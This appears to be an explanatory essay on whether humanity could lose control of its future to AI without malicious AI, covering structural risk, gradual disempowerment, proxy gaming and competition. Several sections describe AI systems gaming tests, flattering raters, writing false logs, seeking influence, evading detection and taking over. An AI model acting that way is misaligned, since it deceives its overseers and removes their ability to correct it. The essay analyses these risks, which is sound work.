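# Could humanity lose control of its future to AI without any malicious AI?

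## What would it mean to lose control without a malicious AI?

In the study of AI risk, loss of control means that people can no longer direct what AI systems do and cannot regain that ability. In the best-known scenario, an AI system acquires a goal its makers never intended, hides it, and takes power to pursue it. In a less familiar scenario, which involves no scheming AI, people hand over one decision after another because machines decide better, faster or more cheaply. Competitors who refuse fall behind, and eventually nobody is in a position to take the decisions back. Some researchers think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Others think that could happen only if some AI system were scheming after all, or that a few powerful people would end up in charge.

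Here, a malicious AI is an AI system that itself aims to gain power over people. It need not hate anyone or be conscious, and it would count as malicious even if it tried to control a power grid only to finish some dull task. Power-seeking is the broader notion of acting to gain or keep influence over resources, people or institutions for any final goal, as companies and politicians also do. An AI system has intent alignment when it tries to do what its operator wants. Misalignment is a gap between what a system pursues and what the people it serves want, and the gap can be small, as when a chatbot flatters its user. A system can therefore be misaligned without being malicious, and much of the argument concerns slightly misaligned systems that don't seek power at all.

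People in this debate also tend to conflate three possible outcomes. In the first, AI systems hold power. In the second, called power concentration, a small group of people holds power and the rest of humanity has little. In the third, nobody is in control, because events result from the interactions of many firms, states and machines, and no single person or system could change their direction.

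### Harm with nobody at fault

Early writing on AI risk mostly sorted harms into misuse, where a person uses the technology to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its designers did not want. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last step in the causal chain. Their example was the railways of 1914. On one prominent reading of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and so helped to widen the war, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but the example illustrates structural risk, which is the risk of harm arising from incentives and interactions among many actors, with no single actor or system at fault. If changing one agent's behaviour would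 barely reduce the danger, it makes sense to examine the conditions that made harm likely before looking for what triggered it.

Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, added the example of the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change without any single culprit. Researchers already recognized that a race between developers tempts each of them to cut corners on safety. Dafoe argued that the same pressure bears on any human value that reduces competitive performance, and he called the result value erosion. Keeping a person in charge of a decision is one such value when the person would make it more slowly or less well than a machine.

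The category has no sharp boundary, because incentives can be a large part of what causes an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss one such case, the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018. The crash looked like a plain accident until investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they worried that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than competitors' cars.

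*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind safety plan that Dafoe co-wrote, includes structural risk but mostly sets it aside. It separates four areas of risk by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, the user does. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, while in a mistake it causes harm without knowing. Structural risks come from dynamics among many people, organisations and systems, where no change to one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would have prevented the harm. The paper's examples include AI systems taking over more and more political and economic responsibilities, which could lead humanity to gradually lose control.

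Shah and colleagues summarise the driver of misalignment as the AI being an adversary, but they define "knowingly" so broadly that it covers any cause of harm already present in the system or its training. A loan model with a statistical bias therefore counts as misaligned. By their definition, an economy could be full of misaligned systems even if none of them were malicious.

The plan leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering should handle most of them. It also leaves out structural risks, which form a much bigger category, often need a separate remedy for each risk, and tend to require norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot supply. The definition of structural risks optimistically assumes that the harms build up slowly enough to leave plenty of time, in principle, to counteract them. Much of the disagreement between critics and defenders is about whether people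 would use that time.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, distinguishes active from passive loss of control in a footnote. In the passive kind, broad adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely on it too much for decisions or other important functions of society. The report's chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind, which it says requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. Passive loss of control does not require a harmful propensity, so the laboratory findings about deceptive models that fill much of that chapter are little evidence for or against it.

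Bengio and colleagues partly cover passive loss of control in a different chapter, on human autonomy, where the evidence concerns individuals. They call the wider social effects "highly speculative" and note that methods to measure them are lacking. That is a fair description of the evidence, so the argument has to be judged on its steps.

### An argument in five steps

The most compact version comes from Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, who published AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* in 2024 on the wiki of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.) It runs roughly as follows:

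1. AI systems will become much more competent than humans at making decisions.
2. People will therefore probably allocate most decisions to AI systems, wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems will also often be able to take decisions that nobody meant to give them, because their skill lets them manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, humans will lose control of the future.
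5. If humans do not control the future, it will be bad according to human values.

The first step requires less than it seems to. Grace, Young and Hart allow the superiority to lie in quality of thought, cheapness or speed, so a system that matches a good human manager at a hundredth of the cost might be enough. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, had earlier collected reasons for doubt. Some tasks leave little room to improve on human performance (people can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and chaos limits how well anyone can forecast the weather). An AI system acting alone should also be compared with a person using the latest AI tools, who will improve as the tools do. Both points are right, but neither blocks the step. As Grace says, a smaller gap means weaker pressure to hand over control, so the loss of control would be slower and other forces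 could more easily offset it.

Competition enters at step 2. Dafoe told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that when one group gains an advantage, the pressure eventually reaches everyone else, who must adopt the same methods or lose resources to the fitter group. Military planners already reason this way. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought his country would embrace autonomous weapons only if adversaries did so first and gained an edge by "operating at machine speed". In that case, a defensive actor would end up delegating to machines even though it had not wanted to.

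Grace argues that this step is limited mainly by trust. If people cannot verify what a system is pursuing, using it is a risk even when it happens to be perfectly aligned, so employers may prefer a somewhat less capable human with tools. The economics seems right, but this protects people only if they trust the right systems, and they are not very good at judging which those are. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably. This is weak evidence about high-stakes delegation, because annotation is very different from the work of a cabinet or a boardroom, and accountability seems to alter the effect. Still, it is some evidence against assuming that people will naturally be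 cautious.

### What remains without manipulation

Step 3 does not belong in an argument about AI without malice. A system that manipulates situations to obtain decisions nobody gave it is gaining influence over people, which is power-seeking by definition. Two of the three supporting quotations have a similar problem, because they are about deception. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, imagines an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, with no way to tell the honest applicants from those who only interview well. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, describes AI systems that deceive people into deploying them widely and then use their positions to disempower them. Only the third quotation, from Paul Christiano in 2014, is about plain delegation. He observes that direct human control gets harder when machines do nearly all productive work,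 including management and investment. The page does not rely heavily on any of the three, and Young says in a footnote that he is 80% confident, on average, that the people quoted endorse this use of their words.

The argument still connects without step 3, because step 2 alone could leave machines making most decisions, but the loss of control would be different in character. Shah and colleagues describe an AI system that favours a particular plan for a new city, and that fabricates polls and hides complaints to get the planners to adopt it. Without manipulation, the planners get accurate polls and all the complaints. They may still adopt the machine's plan, and the next one, but they choose to each time, and they keep any power they decide to keep. An argument that assumes no malicious AI therefore has to explain why people would give away even the power to change their minds, or why formally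 keeping that power would not help.

The argument depends on step 4, which does not follow as written. Grace, Young and Hart themselves object that people do not generally seem to become disempowered by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many "decisions" in carrying out their will. For example, a navigation app picks every turn, but the driver still chooses the destination. In 2022, Grace had criticized the usual argument for relying on a vague notion of "control" and wrongly treating it as zero-sum. She also applied the whole case for AI doom to corporations. They are more capable than any individual, pursue goals that nobody quite shares, and seek power, yet people have so far kept the harm within bounds. Grace also acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect because corporations consist of people, who can restrain them from inside. An automated corporation would lose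 much of that internal restraint.

So for AI to differ from a navigation app, something about the decisions other than their number has to change. It could be speed, if a human veto arrives after the consequences, or scale, since someone supervising a million decisions a day can only check a sample. The most serious candidate is complexity. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap between overseer and system widens, especially at machine scale and speed, and for sufficiently powerful systems they plan to use AI as well as humans for oversight. That may be the best option available, but it means people can control the system being overseen only as well as they control the AI overseeing it. A government that asks one system for a thirty-year pension policy and another to audit it can't check the result as directly as a driver can see whether the car has arrived.

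Overruling an AI system can also become too expensive, even for people who understand it. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile that builds on the 2025 paper of the same name by Jan Kulveit and others, describes a scenario in which a corporate board goes against the advice of its AI systems and the share price collapses because the systems had the better strategy. The board keeps all its formal rights but cannot afford to use them. In the same scenario, officials do not understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them successfully.

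Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing a system, and institutions able to revise the whole arrangement. On their account, disempowerment becomes permanent when people have no realistic way to restore their influence, which could happen even if humanity survives and prospers. With that condition added, step 4 is close to true by definition, and the open question is whether heavy delegation in fact wears away the means of reversing it. One small piece of evidence suggests that it can. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of clinicians whose ability to spot tumours unaided was about 6% lower a few months after AI support was introduced. Such a decline makes human skill less useful as a fallback, though a hospital that noticed could retrain its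 staff, and the study does not show whether institutions lose the ability to govern.

### Would it be bad?

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward), accepts something like the first four steps and rejects the fifth. China Daily reported in September 2025 that he predicts power will naturally flow to the most intelligent agents and wants people to embrace the change "with courage, pride and a sense of adventure". In *The future of AI*, the abstract for a February 2026 talk, Sutton (2026) called AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and urged decentralised cooperation over central control based on fear. He also argues on ethical grounds that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be wrong, and holds that they might one day become humanity's successors, according to *What is the future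 of AI alignment?* from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. He told an audience in Singapore that superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good" (NUS News, *Experience beats knowledge*).

Sutton's inevitability claim barely weakens step 5, since an outcome can be both inevitable and bad. The claim is also less certain than he suggests. Grace points out that elephants do not rule gnats despite being smarter, and that people with an IQ of 130 seem to earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Power also depends on money, allies, legal standing and trust, and people can decide how much of these to give machines. The ethical point is stronger. If future AI systems have interests that matter, a future that humans do not control might still be good. But that depends on which systems inherit it, and there is no particular reason to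 expect undirected competition to select worthy ones. 80,000 Hours accepts that humanity might one day knowingly hand the future to descendants it admires, but worries about an unintended handover that few people would endorse, perhaps to systems with no conscious experience.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, considers step 5 in terms of human interests. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Kulveit paper, he argues that handing off decisions to AI could be very good. He describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and thinks aligned AI could do better on all three counts. It could also give people more effective control over events by getting them more of what they want. He thinks refusing to hand over decisions might be a grave mistake, and compares it to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

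Cotra's heir is also a child, and neither she nor Davidson thinks the child should run the company. Cotra worries that the child cannot tell a good manager from one who only seems good, while Davidson assumes a good manager and asks why the child should interfere. He states this assumption when he objects to keeping humans in place "even once we have strong evidence of deep alignment". Given such evidence, step 5 fails as a general claim, and anyone who still objects to the handover must value human control for its own sake. Without that evidence, Davidson's argument does not justify handing anything over, though competition may push people to do it anyway. Shah and colleagues, who work at a leading AI developer, call misalignment an open problem and consider levels of difficulty ranging from "current methods are largely sufficient" to "nobody can effectively oversee a superhuman system".

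## Could the pursuit of measurable goals take control away from people?

In the AI Impacts argument, people hand over decisions because machines make better ones, which leaves open why people could not take those decisions back. In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered a possible reason. He thinks AI could make society very good at reaching goals it can measure, while the goals people care about, which are often harder to measure, influence events less and less. In Part I of his post, this happens slowly and without a coup. In Part II, some AI systems seek influence for themselves. Both parts describe what he expects if developers fail to solve intent alignment. In a comment on the post, he wrote that his median expectation is that they solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe.

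### How a measure can displace a goal

Part I begins with trial and error. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants can't work this way, because no quick result shows whether they succeeded. They have to understand what they are doing and why it would help. Christiano gives five pairs of goals that differ in this respect:

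| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them work out what is true |
| Reducing their feeling of uncertainty | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
| Improving reported life satisfaction | Helping people live good lives |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing effective control over resources |

The goals on the left are already easier to pursue. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap, because it can search through a huge number of strategies and keep whatever scores well. Tobias Baumann, another researcher, objected in the comments that organisations have always chased what they can measure, and that a truly general intelligence should be able to pursue the goals on the right as well. Christiano accepted that nothing about AI in general makes it favour measurable goals. He was guessing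 about machine learning as people practise it, and he thought that overcoming the problem would, in a real sense, require solving alignment. Training on human ratings helps, because people can reward qualities that nobody could write into a formula. But people rate how good a result looks to them. The talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) describes how a system could earn high ratings by flattering people, gaming the tests they run on its code, or writing false logs to hide errors.

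Next, the proxies stop matching what people want. Companies at first make a profit by serving customers, but a strong enough pursuit of profit eventually leads them to manipulate customers, capture regulators, extort and steal. Investors in these companies try to use the proceeds to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Law enforcement reduces complaints and raises people's reported sense of security by hiding its failures and intimidating those who might complain. Laws designed to look helpful end up making it harder for citizens to see the problems those laws were meant to solve.

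Suppose a police force has 100 units of effort. Each unit spent on prevention cuts reported crime by 1, and each unit spent on discouraging reports cuts it by 3. The force gets its best score by putting all its effort into discouraging reports, which lowers reported crime by 300 and leaves actual crime unchanged. A mayor who sees only the reported figure would rate this force three times as highly as one that spent everything on prevention. This can happen without anyone involved wanting power, as long as the search for tactics is good enough to find the higher-scoring one and the mayor can't see the difference.

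CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity, is a partial real-world parallel. Its results affect officers' promotion and pay. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) says that CompStat initially made cities much safer, but also led officers to under-report crime and to target people of the same race and age as known offenders. In one year in New York, reported crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. These figures are rough, because Clarke took them from a podcast. The case also gives optimists some support, because crime seems to have fallen a lot even under a badly distorted measure, and the manipulation was discovered.

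Christiano expects repairs like this to work for a while. In the invented city, the mayor could survey residents about crimes they never reported, so that discouraging reports lowers the combined figure by only 0.5 per unit. Prevention would then be the best tactic again, until the search found another trick worth more than 1, such as steering the survey towards quiet streets. As society gets more complicated, people can no longer find the tricks and fix the measures unaided, so they use trial and error for the repairs too. But trial and error needs a measure of what counts as a good repair, and that measure can be gamed in the same way.

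There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a time, experts would disagree in good faith, and a state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. On Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk research in 2021, Christiano said he pictures a very rich person who keeps giving instructions to subordinates, to no effect. This person owns a great deal on paper but cannot find out what is happening or whom to hold accountable.

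### Where malice enters

Part I is not purely a case of harm without malice, because a system that sets out to coerce citizens or capture regulators is seeking power, even if its only goal is to improve a crime statistic. Some of the same damage could happen without any system seeking power. If a police department repeatedly tests complaint forms and keeps whichever produces the fewest complaints, the form may get longer every year. By contrast, a system that works out which councillor wants to replace it and then tries to discredit her is seeking power.

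Clarke thinks it matters how general the systems are. An automated police service that has to minimise complaints by the end of the day would not run a long campaign to change public attitudes, though it might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could divide its opponents or cut funding for research into replacing it. Christiano sees no clear boundary between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that isn't pursuing the proxy at all.

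In Part II the systems do seek influence. Training tries out a vast number of behaviors and keeps those that perform well. If it finds a system that understands the world and seeks influence, it will keep that system too, because the system will perform well in order to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often this would happen. He worries because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal developers intend is a narrow target. He is somewhat reassured that training changes systems gradually, because they might learn to do roughly the right thing before they are sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

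Once influence-seeking systems exist, they are hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, they reward systems for seeming nice. Any AI used to detect influence-seekers could seek influence too. In his 2023 talk, Christiano said that a system punished for misbehaving may learn to behave well, or may learn to avoid only the misbehaviour that people would notice. Influence-seeking systems would mostly act usefully until society could no longer recover from many of them failing together. A war or cyberattack might then set off a cascade of failures. Or, without any visible catastrophe, military leaders might one day issue an order and find it ignored.

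This argument is about malicious AI, so it can't show that people would lose control without it. It also depends on the systems failing together. Richard Ngo pointed out in the comments that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and might police one another. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written widely on AI risk, replied that a collective failure doesn't require a tight conspiracy, citing the many Chinese commanders who became warlords in the same period. Ngo later became less confident in the scenario because it was vague about what the systems would do.

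### Competition without a culprit

A different argument starts from competition between companies and states, and doesn't depend on what any particular AI system is trying to do. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever people or machines carry out the steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off will hurry back. It may be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by changing only that person's.

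In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The most automated companies trade increasingly with each other, forming a "production web" that can eventually mine, build and manufacture without outside input. Prices fall and goods are plentiful, so regulators struggle to show that anyone has been harmed, and even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or just keeping it content. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humans die out. In other versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate instead of being bypassed, but the ending is the same. Countries with strict regulations loosen them or lose importance.

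The story assumes that competition stays intense, that governments eventually fall behind, and that machines can one day run production without people. It also assumes some misalignment. In it, the companies' real objectives are opaque and come from training that rewarded productive business practices. If each company's AI reliably did what its shareholders wanted, it is hard to see why it would let them suffocate. Even without misalignment, boards could plausibly choose to loosen their control, each telling its AI to stop waiting for approval because rivals had already done so, but this explains a loss of oversight better than it explains extinction.

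A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how competition between companies might leave people comfortable but take away most of their influence, unless owners or governments stop it. Suppose a company's growth rate is proportional to the share of its income that it reinvests. If a company that reinvests everything grows 100-fold, one that gives 5% of its income to people grows about 79-fold (100 to the power 0.95). But if waiting for human approval halves a company's growth rate, it grows only 10-fold and ends up a tenth the size of a rival that doesn't wait. Supporting people would therefore be fairly cheap, but letting them check every decision could ruin the company.

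Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a similar argument from evolution. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later generations resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, because there are many different systems, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers adopt some more widely than others. Hendrycks expects the systems that spread most to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, people are more likely to switch off a system that is easy to remove than one that a company relies on for its daily work, so the second system survives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and gives the example of AI systems that help people develop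 more intelligent successors that happen to be harder for humans to interpret.

The three conditions are easy to meet, but they don't determine which traits spread. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology, but Chrome displaced Internet Explorer largely because users found it faster, safer and more compatible with the web. Dog breeders have likewise long selected for obedience. Selection favours selfish AI only where buyers can't distinguish a useful system from one that seems useful, or where the harm falls on somebody else. Hendrycks gives examples of both. A system may tell its owner what the owner wants to hear, and a company may gain by changing an instruction from "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law". He assumes that such pressures will outweigh safety rules and customers' preference for reliable products, though he accepts that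 unprecedented global coordination could prevent this by limiting competition. He also expects the selected systems to become deceptive and power-seeking, so his account does involve malicious AI, which competition produces.

### Would people be able to repair it?

Clarke asked why people wouldn't change course once the proxies failed, and identified five obstacles. Anyone who gives up AI falls behind in the short term. People who profit from the systems lobby against regulation. Because the figures look good, people honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong. Society comes to depend on the systems and loses the skills to replace them. Finally, the systems act to block changes that would lower their scores.

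One critic of this list argues that only the last obstacle could make the loss permanent, and that this obstacle requires power-seeking AI. The others may delay a repair, but the critic sees no reason why they would get much worse over hundreds of years. For example, YouTube's recommendation system started out maximising clicks, and YouTube later changed it to learn from human feedback. This is a good objection to the view that every bad proxy is permanent. But YouTube was the system's only owner, could see the problem and had the means to fix it, and its fix replaced one measure with another. An economy in which millions of systems depend on each other would have no single owner able to do the same.

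One of Clarke's historical precedents is early farming, which arguably made people less healthy, though researchers dispute some of the evidence. Farming communities still grew larger than their foraging neighbours and displaced them, and after some generations they had too many people and too few foraging skills to go back. Competition and dependence can therefore keep a harmful change in place for thousands of years without any malicious technology. But the farmers still ran their own societies, so this is not a precedent for humans losing control.

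The colonisation of New Zealand is closer to a loss of control. Māori tribes traded land for guns partly because tribes without guns were devastated in war, and trade with the British at first left Māori better off. By 1872 the British had gained substantial influence over the country's future. They had also broken agreements, confiscated land and fought wars to get it, so the case fits Part II better than it fits a decline without malice.

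Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, doubts that the world of Part I could last. He wrote in the comments that if AI systems are fairly well aligned, people will immediately use them to build better-aligned ones and undo most of the manipulation. If people have already lost the power to do that, he expected them to go on to a near-total loss of control. Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, also expected AI to strengthen human reasoning enough to solve the problems in Part I by default. Another commenter objected that moderately aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to work on alignment, and that people could catch this only if they could check the results.

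Earlier in the same exchange, Christiano had conceded part of Shulman's point. He said that Part I describes the last period in which people could still have acted, and that this period could seem quite brief to an onlooker. He expected a takeover by robots to follow perhaps about a year later. He focused on the earlier period because it is too late to do anything once robot armies are killing people. On this view, Part I explains how people could miss their chance to prevent a takeover, and a long, peaceful decline becomes a less likely ending.

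With a still faster transition, malicious AI might arrive before proxies had time to wear away human control as Part I describes. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the best-known proponent of the view that a single AI system could improve itself to superintelligence while the world still looks much like today's, and then take over. In the interview with Filan, Christiano guessed that one to five years would separate AI that doubles human productivity from AI that makes human labour obsolete, and said Yudkowsky would see a good chance of it taking about a month. Christiano acknowledges in his post that a fast enough takeoff would look more like the familiar sudden takeover, with the same basic problems arising inside one AI laboratory, so the disagreement is mostly about timing.

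Wei Dai described risks that could remain even if AI systems did what their users asked. People might use AI to spread ideas as a weapon, until everyone was "effectively insane". Groups might settle space with their AI systems and build terrible utopias, or societies might fix their values permanently before understanding them. Christiano agreed that these were risks but classed them as separate from intent alignment. These risks also weaken Shulman's case for repair, because people have to recognise a problem before they use AI to fix it. Christiano told Filan that he too was scared of humanity making a mistake in deciding what it wants. A society that had made such a mistake would be happy with the result, and nobody outside it would be there to suggest trying again.

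## Would institutions still serve people whose work they no longer need?

Shulman's hope that people would use AI to repair the damage assumes that companies and governments would still have reasons to respond to them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt this, arguing that institutions serve people for two reasons. The first is explicit control, which people exercise by voting, choosing what to buy and striking. The second is that institutions need human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative, whatever their leaders would prefer. The paper calls this implicit alignment and suggests that it matters more than explicit control. AI that did the same work better or more cheaply would end this dependence. It would also weaken explicit control, since strikes put little pressure on an employer who doesn't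 need the workers.

Gradual disempowerment is the slow and eventually irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state that would follow if institutions no longer needed most people. It would not require a coordinated seizure of power. Unlike Christiano's scenarios, it could happen even if every AI system did what its operator asked, because the operators would be responding to those institutions' incentives.

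The central claim is hard to test, because every institution so far has depended on people. Pensioners are a partial test, since they do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. So explicit control, such as voting, can achieve a lot for people who are not economically useful, at least while the workers who pay for pensions expect to retire one day.

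### Wages and spending

Kulveit and colleagues describe the modern economy as mostly people producing things for other people. They estimate that labour has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and that consumer spending accounts for around 70% of GDP. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the harder ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but somebody has to know which sum to do. If AI can do the harder tasks too, wages stop being the main way people get money, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

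The US Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a lower official figure for labour's share, 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). This is the lowest since the series began in 1947, down from 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). A separate Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter and is on track for its first full year below half since 1929 (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

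These series define labour's share differently, so the gap between 60% and 52.8% is not evidence of a fall. But the Bureau's series has dropped by 11 points since 2000, which makes the share look less stable than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Much of the drop came before AI could do much office work, and GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. Consumer spending also stayed near 70% of GDP while labour's share was falling. Households evidently have other sources of money, although this is weak evidence of what they could spend if labour's share approached zero.

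Rising wages wouldn't guarantee that people's work will still be needed later, either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which AI takes over tasks one by one until it does them all. Wages rise at first, because output grows and the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck, but they collapse before automation is complete. The model assumes that full automation arrives within a fixed time, so it can't show that full automation will happen, but it does show why a good labour market might give little warning of a collapse.

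Competition pushes companies towards AI for the reasons Critch gave, and the paper adds two more. First, employers have to pay social security contributions for people and follow rules on minimum wages and safety, but they face few equivalent costs for AI systems. Second, if students and employers expect machines to take over a profession, they have less reason to invest in training for it, so the human alternative gets worse before the machines are ready.

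People could lose economic influence while getting richer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the economy grows fiftyfold while the share of spending that people direct falls from 90% to 9%. People would then spend five times as much as before. This would be relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but their share of influence shrinks. The other 91% of spending might go toward building computing infrastructure for purposes no human chose.

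In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs. Continuing the example, suppose AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until food costs a hundred times as much. A household that used to spend a tenth of its income on food could now spend everything and get only half as much. The same could happen if suppliers stopped making goods for humans because machines were more profitable customers. But relative disempowerment becomes absolute only if people also can't use law or taxation to reserve what they need, which requires the state to fail them as well.

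### Ideas that no longer need healthy hosts

The argument about culture uses an analogy with evolution. Beliefs, practices and stories compete to spread, and until now they could spread only through people. Useful ones, such as recipes or ways of settling disputes, often helped communities grow. An idea that ruined its community tended to disappear along with it, which limited how much damage any idea could do. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read most of what circulates, a harmful idea might keep spreading even as the people who hold it do badly.

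Societies have slowly learned to be wary of spam and online propaganda, habits that Kulveit and colleagues call cultural antibodies. An AI system that can test huge numbers of messages might find ones that exploit human weaknesses faster than people can learn to resist them.

AI behaviour can spread from one model to another through human culture. An early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in unrelated systems, including Meta's Llama 3.1. The harm was small, and companies now usually modify their models to prevent such behaviour. According to the argument, this kind of correction will become harder.

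Natural selection among cultures was also a weaker safeguard than it may sound, because it removes only the very worst ideas. People have had to deal with the rest deliberately. Foot-binding in China, for example, lasted for centuries because it injured women without destroying the communities that practised it, and reformers ended it by campaigning against it. The loss of cultural selection therefore matters most if AI also weakens people's ability to argue and campaign.

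Culture can also leave people relatively disempowered. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which modern tools have made more expressive than ever in some ways, but which have little influence over the states around them. They also describe a more extreme scenario in which networks of AI systems override human judgment and exploit people for the systems' own goals, which would be power-seeking and therefore a case of malicious AI.

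### States that can do without their citizens

Governments need people to pay taxes, fight wars and carry out orders. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make states more inclusive. A government that wants a skilled workforce and a motivated army has reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even some autocracies invested heavily in education to grow their economies, and Kulveit and colleagues count this among the reasons South Korea and Taiwan later became democracies.

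AI could weaken each of these ties. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd or turn against a ruler who antagonises them, but automated forces might do neither. Better surveillance could help governments stop protests before they grew. Laws that AI systems wrote and interpreted might become so complicated that citizens needed an AI system to understand their rights.

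Some states already depend relatively little on their citizens' taxes. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live on oil or similar revenue. Without much need to tax people, their governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and citizens have less leverage to demand representation. The sociologist Miguel Centeno made a related argument about nineteenth-century Latin America. Governments there paid for wars more by borrowing or selling commodities, such as Peruvian guano, than by taxing their populations, and he thought this held back the development of the state.

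Drago and Laine (2025) build on this comparison in *The Intelligence Curse*. Rentier states often do worse than economically diverse countries at improving ordinary people's lives, because their rulers gain little by investing in their people. Drago and Laine expect AI that replaces labour to give governments and companies the same incentives on a larger scale. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and staff its army, whereas a state with sufficiently capable AI might not.

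The comparison with resource-rich countries is better evidence that institutions would serve people less well than that the decline would be severe. The economist Paul Krugman calls the resource curse, the idea that resource-rich countries tend to do worse in the long run, a "familiar though controversial" proposition. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes, although Norway's government still taxes its citizens and relies on their work.

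Much of this argument also leads to concentrated power, which is a different outcome from the one in the paper's title. An army that never refuses an order gives power to whoever gives the orders. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials, "if successfully controlled", wouldn't build power bases of their own, which is one reason rulers would want them. For nobody to be in control, the rulers would have to lose control too, perhaps because they relied on AI systems to tell them what was happening, what the law was and which choices they had. Kulveit and colleagues do expect decisions to become disconnected even from politicians, but their evidence about taxes and armies doesn't establish this.

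### When one institution tries to correct another

If the economy stopped providing for people, the state could tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues think this could shift the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens who used to fund the government through their work would now depend on it for their income. They would lose the leverage that taxpayers have, so the government would have less reason to care about them. It would also gain leverage over them, since it could threaten to cut their payments.

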